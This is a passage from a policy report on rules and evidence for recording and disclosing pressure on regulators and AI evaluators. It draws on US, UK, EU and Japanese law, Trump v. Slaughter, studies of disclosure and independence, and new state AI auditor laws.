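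This makes the person who wanted the meeting responsible for recording it, so an overworked official doesn't have to remember to. It also lets that person choose the wording, and a lobbyist who made a veiled threat is unlikely to put it in the memo. When members of Congress or other federal agencies approach the FCC, its own staff may have to record the contact, but only if it is substantial and clearly meant to affect the outcome.

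Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, applies to the White House. OIRA, a White House office, reviews agencies' important rules before publication. The order requires OIRA to keep a public log of its conversations with outsiders about a rule, including the dates, names and subjects. OIRA must also invite the agency to any meeting with those outsiders. After the rule is published, OIRA must release the documents it exchanged with the agency, and the agency must identify what changed during the review and which changes OIRA suggested.

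If the last of these duties had applied to an AI overseer, readers could have seen that a clause was weakened and which office asked for the change. But the order covers rules, so it wouldn't apply to a test result. It also covers only the review itself, not every call from the White House, and nobody can enforce it in court. In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's amendments to the order but kept the order itself. A month later, he extended it to independent agencies, which on paper made them subject to both the disclosure duties and the White House's control.

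### Reporting interference to a regulator

After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress made it unlawful for supervisors at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with the work of employees who check aircraft designs on behalf of the FAA (49 U.S.C. § 44742).

Under the FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024), an act is interference if a reasonable person would conclude that someone intended it to influence how an employee performs ODA duties. The FAA therefore doesn't have to prove what a manager was thinking. Conflicting duties also count as interference, even if nobody meant any harm, as does changing an employee's pay, job or place of work because she reported a concern or was considering reporting one. This definition covers some unspoken threats that a rule about explicit threats would miss.

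The FAA set deadlines for each step:

1. The company tells the FAA about every report of alleged interference within two business days of learning of it, with the available evidence.
2. An administrator at the company finishes investigating within 30 days, unless the FAA agrees to an extension.
3. Within 15 days of finishing, the company sends the FAA its conclusion and, if it found interference, the causes and its remedies.
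4. The FAA team that oversees the company accepts or rejects the report, and a separate FAA panel checks that decision.

Employees can also report interference directly to the FAA. Each year the company must ask all of them, in an anonymous survey, whether they know of any unreported interference. Every quarter, the FAA's oversight teams must count the reports they receive, even when the count is zero.

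The survey is valuable because it gives the FAA something to compare with the official count. If a company formally reports two incidents in a year and 30 employees anonymously describe others, the FAA knows that people are afraid to report or don't trust the process. A register alone would show only the two. However, the FAA limited the survey's effect in 2024 by removing a requirement for a full investigation whenever the anonymous answers revealed unreported interference. It called the requirement an error.

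The other weak points are that the company investigates itself and that the reports go to the FAA, with no duty to publish them. The policy was also set to expire in September 2025, though the FAA intended to move its procedures into a permanent order, and the underlying law does not expire with the policy.

A regulator that learns of pressure can punish it. Before the new law, the FAA proposed penalties of $1.25 million against Boeing over claims that managers in South Carolina had put undue pressure on these employees (FAA, 2020). Boeing later paid $1.21 million to settle two cases that included such claims, according to the FAA. After a 737 MAX lost a door plug in flight, the FAA proposed fines of $3,139,319 for several violations (FAA, 2025). One was that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule,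 although the member had decided the plane did not meet the standards.

The last case involved an identifiable request, a reason for it and a refusal on technical grounds. Investigators of AI oversight rarely get all three. The case is weaker evidence that the reporting duty works, because the FAA did not say in its announcement how it had learned of the pressure. The fines also covered hundreds of quality violations, so the total doesn't show how much was for the pressure. Even the total is far less than the price of one airliner, and a company in a hurry might find it worth paying. The penalty on individual supervisors may deter more, since a supervisor gains much less from an early delivery than the company.

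Japan took a broader approach after Fukushima. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced the discredited regulator in 2012, made it policy to record its staff's meetings with nuclear operators and publish who attended and what they discussed. Nobody has to decide whether a meeting involved pressure before recording it, so the records also include long, friendly contact.

A routine log still depends on officials using it. In 2013 the authority removed a senior official who had privately given an operator a draft assessment of possible faults beneath one of its reactors. A log of every meeting also produces the pile of paper that Wagner warned about. A reader looking for one improper request among several thousand technical discussions needs to be able to search the log by date, name and subject.

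### Overruling a body in public

Some laws give elected politicians the last word but regulate how they use it. The Bank of England has set British interest rates since 1997, and the Bank of England Act 1998 confirmed its independence. Section 19 of the Act contains a *published override*, which lets the Treasury direct the Bank on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances if it believes the public interest requires this. The Treasury must consult the Bank's governor and make a formal order, which goes before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case. The section has no exception for secret orders.

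No government has used this power. The need to justify an order in Parliament may have deterred chancellors, they may never have had a good enough reason to override a decision on interest rates, or they may have made their wishes known privately. The Act doesn't stop a chancellor from telephoning the governor, so the public can't know whether ministers are using the official route unless private contacts are recorded too.

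Under the Energy Act 2013, ministers can give directions to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the safety regulator that licenses British nuclear sites. They can't use a direction to settle a particular regulatory case, except on national security matters. They must lay directions before Parliament unless they consider that publication would harm national security.

This division would suit AI testing because ministers could set priorities where Parliament could see them, but could not dictate findings. The security exception is harder to copy safely, because many AI findings relate to security and the minister who wants to keep a direction secret also decides whether the exception applies. With a yearly count of unpublished directions, Parliament would at least know how often ministers relied on the exception, and an attacker would learn very little.

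No statute creates such an arrangement for the UK AI Security Institute, so no override law required Prime Minister Burnham to disclose his request about its directors' letter.

### Forbidding instructions

Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives the European Central Bank (ECB) stronger protection. The ECB, the national central banks and their decision-makers may not seek or take instructions from EU institutions, governments or anyone else. Governments and EU institutions also promise not to try to influence them.

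The ban doesn't require anyone to record attempts at pressure. If a finance minister privately urges a governor to cut interest rates and the governor ignores him, the minister has probably broken his promise, and the public may never find out. The ban gets its force from governors' protection against dismissal. A government may remove a national central bank governor only if he no longer meets the conditions for the job or is guilty of serious misconduct, and he can challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice. In 2019 the court annulled Latvia's decision to bar its governor from office during a corruption investigation, because Latvia had not produced enough evidence against him.

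The AI Act has a weaker provision. Article 70 requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and their members to avoid anything incompatible with their duties. It does not expressly forbid instructions or require anyone to record them. A minister could argue that general guidance leaves an authority impartial in each case. An authority would have a good argument against an order to clear one company's product, but it would have to make that argument itself.

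Article 70 also requires governments to give these authorities enough money and staff and to report regularly to the Commission on whether they have done so. This partly addresses pressure through budgets, because a sudden cut would appear in the report. The article does not cover the EU AI Office. The Commission's members may not take instructions from governments, but they can instruct their own officials, including the office's staff.

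### What an American president can order

American law has moved in the opposite direction. Executive Order 14215, from February 2025, requires independent agencies to answer to the president. They must submit important rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, consult White House officials on their priorities and create a position for a White House liaison. The White House budget office can adjust how they spend their money. Every employee must follow the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

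Only the rule on legal questions comes close to dictating conclusions, but it concerns what a statute means and gives nobody authority over test results. Still, an agency's lawyers might have to accept a reading of its statute that does not allow a test its engineers want to run.

The larger change came on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. In March 2025 President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). By statute he could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

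The Court held, by six votes to three, that the limit on his power was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who answers to the voters for its use and so must be able to dismiss the officials who exercise it. The FTC exercises that power by writing binding rules, deciding cases against businesses and suing in federal court. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected the FTC and that Congress had used as a model for other independent commissions.

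The Supreme Court did not define executive power, but it accepted that a body with no executive power may be independent of the president. It contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only help Congress to legislate. A centre that tested AI models and reported to Congress might therefore qualify for independence. A centre that could stop a model's release almost certainly would not, because it would be enforcing the law against private companies.

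An American overseer may therefore have to choose between independence and power. The hardest case is a body that can compel a company to hand over a model for testing but can't block the model. Its defenders would say it is investigating in aid of Congress. The president's lawyers would reply that giving orders to a private company is an executive power, no matter how little the body does with the results.

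Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, concluded more broadly that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, and that an AI regulator would too. He is probably right about any regulator that could block a release. But the Court ruled only on the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar removal protections at dozens of other agencies as "on precarious legal footing", which leaves some room for a different result.

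The Supreme Court treated the Federal Reserve separately in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding Fed governors' protection from removal because of the bank's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrow ruling that the administration had not let Lisa Cook argue her case before firing her. Lower courts had already kept her in office while she sued, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*. Neither ground helps an AI overseer much, because an AI oversight body does not descend from the early national banks, and a right to be heard before dismissal for cause does little for an official whom the president can dismiss without cause.

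Christopher Hanson, who was dismissed from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was protected by a statute that resembled the FTC's. Because the commission writes rules and issues licences, that protection probably wouldn't survive a challenge after *Slaughter*. Collin Burns, who was dismissed within days from the Commerce Department's testing centre, had less legal protection. Congress had neither established the centre by statute nor given its director a fixed term. The Court did not decide whether the president can directly dismiss officials whom a department head appointed, but this hardly matters if the department head is willing to dismiss them for him.

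Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, predicted chaos for agencies and lower courts. According to the Congressional Research Service, Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but cautioned that Congress might never have given these commissions so much power had it known that the president would control them, and that taking the power back may now require enough votes to override a veto. Anyone drafting a law for a powerful federal AI overseer has to decide beforehand whether it should have that power if the president controls it.

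The ruling concerns the federal executive, so it gives the president no power to dismiss a state regulator or the head of METR.

### Why a duty to record may survive

A recording duty requires somebody to write down the president's order, but it doesn't restrict what he may lawfully order or whom he may dismiss. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of general procedural rules that Congress sets for agencies' work, such as those in the Administrative Procedure Act. It suggests that Congress could limit presidential influence with further procedures, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority that needs support from the other party. The service did not specifically discuss a recording duty, but one should be easier to defend than those measures because, unlike them, it could not stop an agency from acting.

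The reasoning in *Slaughter* also supports disclosure. Roberts defended presidential control by arguing that it lets voters know whom to credit or blame for a decision. They can't know this if the president's staff give an instruction by telephone and the agency presents the result as its own technical judgement. A law that made the instruction public would serve the accountability that the Court used to justify presidential control.

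*Myers v. United States*, the 1926 decision on which *Slaughter* relies most, also offers support. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that some officials have duties of a judicial kind, which the president cannot properly control in a particular case, though he could still remove the official afterwards because of the decision. On this view, the power to dismiss an official doesn't automatically include a power to dictate her findings in secret. But Taft's remark is an old aside, and *Slaughter* treats an agency's in-house judgments as executive power, which may leave defenders of *Portland Audubon* less of his exception to rely on.

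A president could also object that his conversations with subordinates are privileged, since advisers speak more frankly in private. The court in *Costle* let his prodding stay off the record partly out of respect for his need to consult them. He could also argue that a law covering only White House calls is an attempt to shame him out of using a constitutional power, rather than a general rule about procedure. A duty to record approaches from everyone outside the overseer's decision procedure, including companies and members of Congress, would be harder to attack on this ground. A short delay in disclosing sensitive material would also help.

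The more practical danger is that courts uphold the duty to record but officials stop complying with it. The president can now fire an official the day after she records a call from the White House, without giving a reason, and her successor may then be reluctant to record such calls. Protection from dismissal used to make it safer to keep an honest record, so the duty will work less well without it. Sending each entry automatically to someone the president can't dismiss would reduce the risk. Section 557(d) contains a small precedent, since it says that the rule doesn't authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress.

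| Rule | Who reports | What | When | To whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 557(d), US formal hearings | The official involved | Private contacts about the merits | No set deadline | The public record | A party may lose its case |
| FCC permit-but-disclose rule | The person who made the presentation | Who attended, and the data and arguments | Usually within two business days | The public file | A fine or loss of the claim |
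| Executive Order 12866 | OIRA and the agency | Outside contacts during review; changes to the rule | A running log; the rest after publication | The public | None that a court can enforce |
| Section 44742 and FAA policy | The manufacturer | Alleged interference with delegated staff | Within two business days | The FAA | Civil penalties; loss of delegated powers |
| Japanese nuclear regulator's policy | The regulator's staff | Meetings with operators | After each meeting | The public | Staff discipline |
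| Bank of England Act, section 19 | The Treasury | Its order to the Bank | After making the order | Parliament | The order lapses without approval |
| Energy Act 2013 | The minister | Directions to the nuclear regulator, with a security exception | After giving the direction | Parliament | None specific to non-disclosure |
| Article 130, EU Treaty | Nobody | Instructions are banned, with no duty to log them | Not applicable | Not applicable | Legal action before the EU's Court of Justice |
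| Article 70, AI Act | National governments | The authorities' money and staff, but not pressure on them | Every two years | The European Commission | None specific to pressure |

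## Experiments and statistical studies of disclosure and independence

A law can make officials record outside contacts without changing how anyone behaves. Researchers have studied the practical effects of openness and independence among Vietnamese legislators, central bankers, pollution auditors in India, and volunteers playing advisers.

Disclosing pressure on an overseer could affect three groups. The people applying the pressure might ask for less, or look for a less visible method. The overseer might resist more firmly, or become timid. The audience might judge the overseer's findings more accurately, or stop trusting sound findings along with bad ones. Evidence about one group is a poor guide to the others, and most of the studies cover only one.

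### Disclosure that made advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar. The guessers saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, so they relied on advisers who could examine it closely. Guessers earned more when their guesses were accurate, and so did some advisers. Other advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the guess was too high. Only some guessers learned of this conflict.

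When the conflict of interest was disclosed, guessers did not discount the biased advice enough, and advisers exaggerated more. According to Cain and colleagues, advisers exaggerated more because they felt morally entitled to after giving fair warning, and because they expected the guessers to discount whatever they said.

An invented example shows how disclosing a conflict of interest can leave people worse off. Suppose someone has to guess how much money is in a jar that holds $18. Her adviser has a hidden conflict and suggests $20, and she believes him, so her guess is $2 too high. After the conflict is disclosed, he suggests $25. Because of the warning she subtracts $3, but her guess of $22 is now $4 too high.

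Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, ran further experiments on both motives and found that disclosure backfires when listeners discount the advice too little. Showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side helped. This modestly supports having more than one evaluator test the same AI model.

Coin-jar experiments leave out the feedback, risk of sanctions and professional norms that real advisers face, and some experiments suggest that these reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, replied that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain was defending his own earlier result, but the reply fits AI evaluation quite well. METR and Redwood's worry about discouraging developers affected how they wrote their Hugging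 Face report, though nobody has accused them of lying.

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had a reputation to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. The second conclusion probably does not apply to AI evaluators, because the clients in the experiment needed accurate advice, while an AI company choosing an evaluator may prefer a lenient one.

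The bigger difference is what people have to disclose. In these experiments, the adviser whose conflict of interest was disclosed also gained from misleading others. A tester who records that a minister asked for a softer finding has no bias of her own to excuse, and the record makes it more awkward for her to give in.

The coin-jar results still suggest two risks. An evaluator might accept a company's edits more readily after publishing the company's comments, because readers have been warned. Readers might also not know how far to adjust. If an institute changes a model's rating from "high risk" to "moderate" and discloses that the developer had objected to the first rating, readers learn what the developer wanted but not whether its objection was right. To help readers judge that, the institute would have to publish its reason for the change as well as the developer's request.

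### Legislators and central bankers in public view

*The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran, 2012) studied transparency in Vietnam, where one party controls political careers. Foreign donors had begun to fund transparency projects in authoritarian states, assuming that the media and non-profits could play the role that voters play in a democracy. To test this assumption, the researchers randomly selected delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly and published their questions to ministers online, with scorecards of their performance.

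On average, the publicity had no clear effect on delegates' behavior. But where it was most intense, the selected delegates took less part in debates and were less likely to be re-elected. *Sunshine works*, a World Bank working paper by Anderson, challenged the claim that openness had done harm. Some caution is reasonable, because an effect found in only part of a sample is more likely to be due to chance than one found across the whole sample.

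If the effect is real, it shows that openness can help people who want to punish officials for speaking out. Vietnamese voters could do little to reward an outspoken delegate, while party leaders could end his career. An American official whom the president can dismiss would be in a similar position if she published a White House request. A public record would protect her only if someone with influence over her career, such as Congress or a future employer, valued what she had done.

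The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. Its members are governors based in Washington and presidents of regional Reserve Banks. Until 1993 they did not expect outsiders to read what they said word for word. That year, under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to publish transcripts of their meetings. Hansen, McMahon and Prat explain in *Greater transparency at the Fed has led to better informed though sterile, debate*, a summary of their research, that the transcripts come out after five years.

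Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to compare what members talked about before and after the change. Much else changed in the 1990s, so a simple comparison could mislead. They therefore looked at whether newer members changed more than experienced ones, on the theory that newcomers care more about who is reading because they are still building a reputation.

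Hansen and colleagues found evidence of both discipline and conformity. Members came to meetings better informed, but they were also less willing to depart from the group. The researchers then measured how far each member's remarks influenced what colleagues went on to discuss, and the results suggested that the gain in discipline outweighed the increase in conformity. Their method measures only what members said, though, and a livelier or better-informed discussion does not guarantee a better decision on interest rates.

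The voting record is more concerning. Calomiris (2020), in the Cato Journal, reported that Reserve Bank presidents dissented 241 times between 1957 and 2013 and governors 208 times. From 1994 to 2013, the presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissents. Governors therefore went from about five and a half dissents a year before 1994 to a total of four over the next twenty years. Calomiris believes that members now settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting.

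Publication can't be the whole explanation, because the transcripts covered both groups and the presidents' rate fell only from about 4.6 dissents a year to 3.6. But Calomiris's worry is relevant to AI overseers, because a rule that exposed every internal argument would give staff a reason to argue off the record. Requiring disclosure only of approaches from outsiders would leave testers free to disagree in private.

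The Fed's experience offers some support for delayed publication. Members changed how they spoke even though nobody outside would read the transcripts for five years. Five years might be too long for an AI overseer, since few people would still be using the model by then, but a delay of some months for security reasons need not remove the incentive to behave well.

### Counting pressure on central banks

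Economists have also tried to count attempts at pressure directly. Central banks suit this work because their independence is set out in law, their decisions are public and their results can be seen in prices.

For *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, Binder (2021) compiled quarterly data on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. She read country reports by two business information firms and noted whether each bank was reportedly under political pressure, and whether it was resisting or giving in. In an average year, about 10% of the banks reportedly faced pressure. Politicians nearly always wanted looser policy, which usually means lower interest rates.

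Central banks with strong legal independence also came under pressure. Pressure was more common under left-wing or nationalist leaders, and in countries with few checks on the government or little electoral competition. Inflation was higher and lasted longer in countries where pressure occurred.

Binder (2024) explained that the two firms' regular reports on monetary policy make countries easier to compare. But analysts can't report a private phone call that nobody mentions, so the true rate is probably above 10%. The link with inflation could also run in either direction, since politicians may cause inflation by pressuring the central bank, or may pressure it because a troubled economy has made them desperate.

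*Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence*, a later study with similar data, found that populist governments were far more likely than others to pressure their central banks publicly. When they did, interest rates tended to fall and inflation to rise, even where the bank was formally independent. Public pressure from other governments was not linked to these changes. The paper's explanation is that populist governments are willing to have a damaging public fight, so the bank often makes concessions.

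This weakens the case for disclosure as a deterrent. In the deterrence example, pressure was still worth applying when exposure did no harm to the person applying it, and these governments had made their own pressure public. The study also suggests that publicity does not reliably strengthen the overseer's resistance. However, it covers only pressure that politicians chose to make public. A disclosure rule is more likely to deter a minister who insists on a private call, because he has shown that he does not want people to know about it.

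### What the presidents' diaries made possible

The Presidential Diarist, a National Archives employee assigned to the White House, keeps a minute-by-minute log of the US president's day. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, searched these logs from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Richard Nixon had 160 of them and Bill Clinton had six.

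The logs show that people met, but seldom what they wanted. One entry records that Jimmy Carter met the Fed's chair, Paul Volcker, for 20 minutes at 10:15 on 19 July 1980. Carter might have demanded lower interest rates or asked for advice about inflation. Presidents also have more reason to call the Fed when the economy is in trouble, so a raw count of meetings would mix pressure with ordinary consultation.

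Drechsel dealt with this by starting from a case where the purpose was clear. Nixon wanted a stronger economy before the 1972 election, and he met the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971, compared with an average of three times a quarter over the whole period. In a conversation he secretly taped, Nixon told an adviser that "war is going to be declared" if Burns did not come round. Burns complained in a private diary about a stern letter from the president urging him to expand the money supply.

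There was no written proof that Burns gave in, so Drechsel looked at FOMC votes. Before the election, 20 of the 22 dissents came from members who wanted tighter policy than Burns did. After it, 12 of 17 came from members who wanted easier policy. Burns seems to have kept policy looser than his colleagues thought wise until Nixon had won. This evidence would not exist if FOMC members had already lost the habit of dissenting.

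Drechsel then built a statistical model of meetings, interest rates, prices, output and government finances. He defined a "political pressure shock" as an unexplained rise in meetings that came with lower interest rates and higher prices. He also required that such a shock be the main reason for the surge in meetings in late 1971. He could then use the model to look for similar shocks in other years.

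He found that pressure equal to ten extra meetings in a quarter lowered interest rates by about one percentage point and left prices about 4% higher several years later. It had no clear effect on economic output, so a president who pressures the Fed for growth seems to get mostly inflation. Half of Nixon's pressure over six months would be 17 meetings, which would leave prices roughly 7% higher (1.7 × 4%).

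These estimates are quite uncertain:

- The definition already requires prices to rise in the first two quarters, so only the later rise is a finding.
- At several points the 68% range for the effect on prices lies wholly above zero. That is common practice with models of this kind but a looser test than many fields use.
- The effect is weaker if one leaves out the years before 1951, when the Fed was formally less independent.
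- An earlier version, Drechsel (2024), in *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, put the effect of half of Nixon's pressure above 8%.

Handlan (2024), in *Discussion*, her slides on that earlier version, pointed out that the 1970s also brought many other economic shocks. Drechsel tested one rival explanation by dropping the data on meetings and modelling a general inflationary shock in 1971, when the international system of fixed exchange rates broke down. Prices rose only briefly in that model, which makes it less likely that his result simply reflected that year's turmoil.

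He found that prices rose more when pressure got more press coverage, which is his most uncomfortable result for supporters of disclosure. He counted articles about presidential pressure on the Fed in three major newspapers and looked separately at pressure that led to more coverage. For the same cut in interest rates, prices rose by more than 8% after that pressure, instead of 4%. People who hear that a president is pressuring the Fed may expect more inflation and raise their own prices.

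The study does not show that hiding pressure is safer, because Drechsel's definition includes only pressure that was followed by lower interest rates. He did not measure what happens when the public learns that a central bank refused. The public also had good reason to expect inflation if the Fed was giving in. For AI, the result suggests that a register full of cases in which pressure worked would damage trust in the overseer. Some of that distrust would be deserved, but it could also spread to findings that nobody had tried to change.

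This study would have been impossible without the diaries, whose keepers logged every meeting and were not trying to catch presidents interfering with interest rates. If they had logged only suspicious meetings, Drechsel would not have had the ordinary years he needed for comparison. This strengthens the case for recording all of an overseer's outside contacts.

A second record also helps, so Drechsel checked the presidents' diaries against Fed chairs' calendars where he could. For Presidents Trump and Biden he had only the chairs' calendars, which are less detailed. They show nine contacts in Trump's first term and three under Biden. Nine contacts would be a poor measure of Trump's pressure on the Fed, because he also applied pressure in tweets, which other economists have studied. A contact log can reveal private approaches but can badly understate the total pressure.

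### Auditors who no longer depended on their clients

The strongest experiment tested independence instead of disclosure. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions, and until 2009 each factory chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

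| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | A random draw |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checked the readings | Hardly anyone | Independent engineers, who repeated 20% of them |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay, in the second year only |
| Soot readings just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
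| The same, according to independent checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors charged suspiciously little for an audit, less than it cost to take the samples. They were apparently making up some of the numbers and choosing ones that kept the factory just inside the law. They reported that 93% of factories met the limit for soot and other airborne particles, but when engineers went back to measure, 59% exceeded it.

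Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system wrongly reported about 29% of readings as legal. The reform cut that by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading for a factory in the reformed group. Their honesty depended on who chose and paid them, so the improvement did not come from recruiting better people.

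About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, whom the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The size of the reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

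The experiment cannot show which part of the reform worked, such as the repeat measurements or central payment, because every factory in the reformed group got all the parts together. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. Paying auditors centrally does little good if a factory can still pick a lenient one, nor does assigning them at random if the fee does not cover the work.

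Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped at the start of the second year, exactly when the reward for accuracy began, which suggests that the reward may have had an effect. But all the auditors of those factories became eligible together, so there was no randomly chosen group without the reward to compare them with. Something else that happened at the same time might have caused the jump.

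### What carries over to AI overseers

The Gujarat result is the best reason to worry when an AI company chooses and pays its own evaluator, as Anthropic is doing with Accenture. Accenture's concern for its reputation may not be enough to keep it honest, since the risk of losing their licences did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. Proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common fund would copy one part of the Gujarat reform, and nobody knows how much of the effect that part would produce on its own.

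The other parts are harder to copy. A random draw needs a pool of qualified auditors, and Gujarat had 42 firms in the first year. Only a handful of organisations can test the most advanced AI models, and if the draw were among three or four of them, a company would have a good idea of which one it would get. Factories in Gujarat also risked closure if they did not submit an audit, while most AI testing is voluntary.

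Repeat measurements might work better for AI than for smoke, because a chimney's output changes from day to day, while a second team can run the same test on an identical copy of a model. The two teams would still have to agree on what counts as a dangerous result. Engineers in Gujarat had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre for airborne particles, but there is no agreed limit for a model's tendency to deceive its testers.

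The regulator in Gujarat also wanted the experiment to succeed. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* describes how the regulator approved the measures under study and joined the research team. The reform therefore protected auditors from their clients with the government's help. The experiment offers no evidence about a testing institute whose own government wants a softer finding, which is the main concern about CAISSI.

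None of these studies tested a rule requiring disclosure of pressure. Cain and colleagues varied what people knew about an adviser's own interests. The Vietnamese and American studies examined the effects of making public what officials themselves said, and Drechsel and Binder measured pressure without varying whether anyone had to report it. Any estimate of how much such a rule would deter a company or a minister, or strengthen an overseer's resistance, is therefore still a guess.

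An institute could, in principle, test disclosure directly by logging outside contacts for all its evaluations but promptly publishing the logs for only half of them, chosen at random. Companies and officials would know beforehand which evaluations were in which half. A second team that did not know could then repeat some of the tests and compare its results with the published findings. The experiment would show the effect of publishing a record but not of keeping one, because the institute would need logs for both halves to tell whether publication reduced the number of attempts to apply pressure.

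The main obstacle is the small number of evaluations. Suppose the institute does 40 a year and pressure would normally distort one finding in ten. Each group of 20 would contain about two distorted findings. If publication prevented half of the distortion, the published group would have one instead of two, a difference that chance could easily produce. Several institutes would have to run the same experiment for years, or measure something more common than distorted findings, such as how many callers ask for a change and how often testers agree.

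## Disclosure rules proposed for AI overseers

Nobody appears to have published a law, bill or detailed proposal that would require AI overseers to record and disclose attempts to influence them. Such a requirement could exist in an agency's internal rules, a private contract or a little-noticed bill. The best-known texts mainly cover auditors' financial ties, their access to models and the publication of their reports. Some would incidentally reveal certain kinds of pressure.

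| Text | Status | Closest it comes to disclosing pressure |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | IVOs report yearly on changes in governance and funding that affect their independence |
| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026; main duties start in 2029 | Auditors tell the company about gaps in their access |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Developers publish a redacted audit report |
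| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, in committee in September 2026 | IVOs report their sources of funding |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Three companies planned to launch it in late 2026 or early 2027 | Rules not public when the plan became known |
| Kalkar and colleagues' design for IVOs | Research proposal, November 2026 | Unresolved disputes stay in the assessment record |
| Proposals for the UN scientific panel on AI | Researchers' proposal, July 2026 | Donors' conditions and records of deliberation |

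### State laws on auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California bills in September, CIO Dive reported. The first, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs. An IVO may charge a market rate to the company it assesses but may not accept a fee that depends on the result. Every year it must tell the agency and the legislature about any change in its governance or funding that bears on its independence.

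The law is more likely to leave a trace of pressure that failed than of pressure that worked. Suppose a developer tells an IVO that it will hire someone else next year unless the IVO deletes a certain paragraph. If the IVO refuses and loses the contract, its next report may have to mention the lost income, but not the paragraph. If the IVO gives in, its funding stays the same and it has nothing to report.

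Legislators also removed provisions that would have affected companies' incentive to influence an IVO. Under an early version, courts in some lawsuits would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit but need not accept it as conclusive. A later version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would have had a seven-member commission write standards, with two seats for businesses that develop or deploy AI. The final law leaves the decisions to the agency, which must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies.

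The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out these audits. Each audit report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had, so a report could show, for example, that a developer allowed four days of testing when the auditor needed three weeks. But the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the developer, which already knows what access it allowed.

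AB 1405 also protects an auditor's employees who report that their employer is breaking the law's rules. A tester whose firm softened a finding to keep a client could therefore report the firm for failing to use independent judgment. However, the reporting system covers misconduct by auditors, so an auditor who resists a developer's threat has no obvious way to report the developer.

The final text restricts auditors' future jobs less than an earlier version, which barred them from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final text only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so they can start job talks the day after it ends.

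Illinois requires audits rather than only regulating those who offer them. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must explain each way the developer has failed to comply. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

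That ban doesn't remove auditors' hope of being hired again, which probably caused much of the misreporting by Gujarat's pollution auditors. The public will also see only the final report, so it wouldn't know if an auditor had changed "failed" in a draft to "partly complied" after a call from the developer.

### The FRONTIER Act

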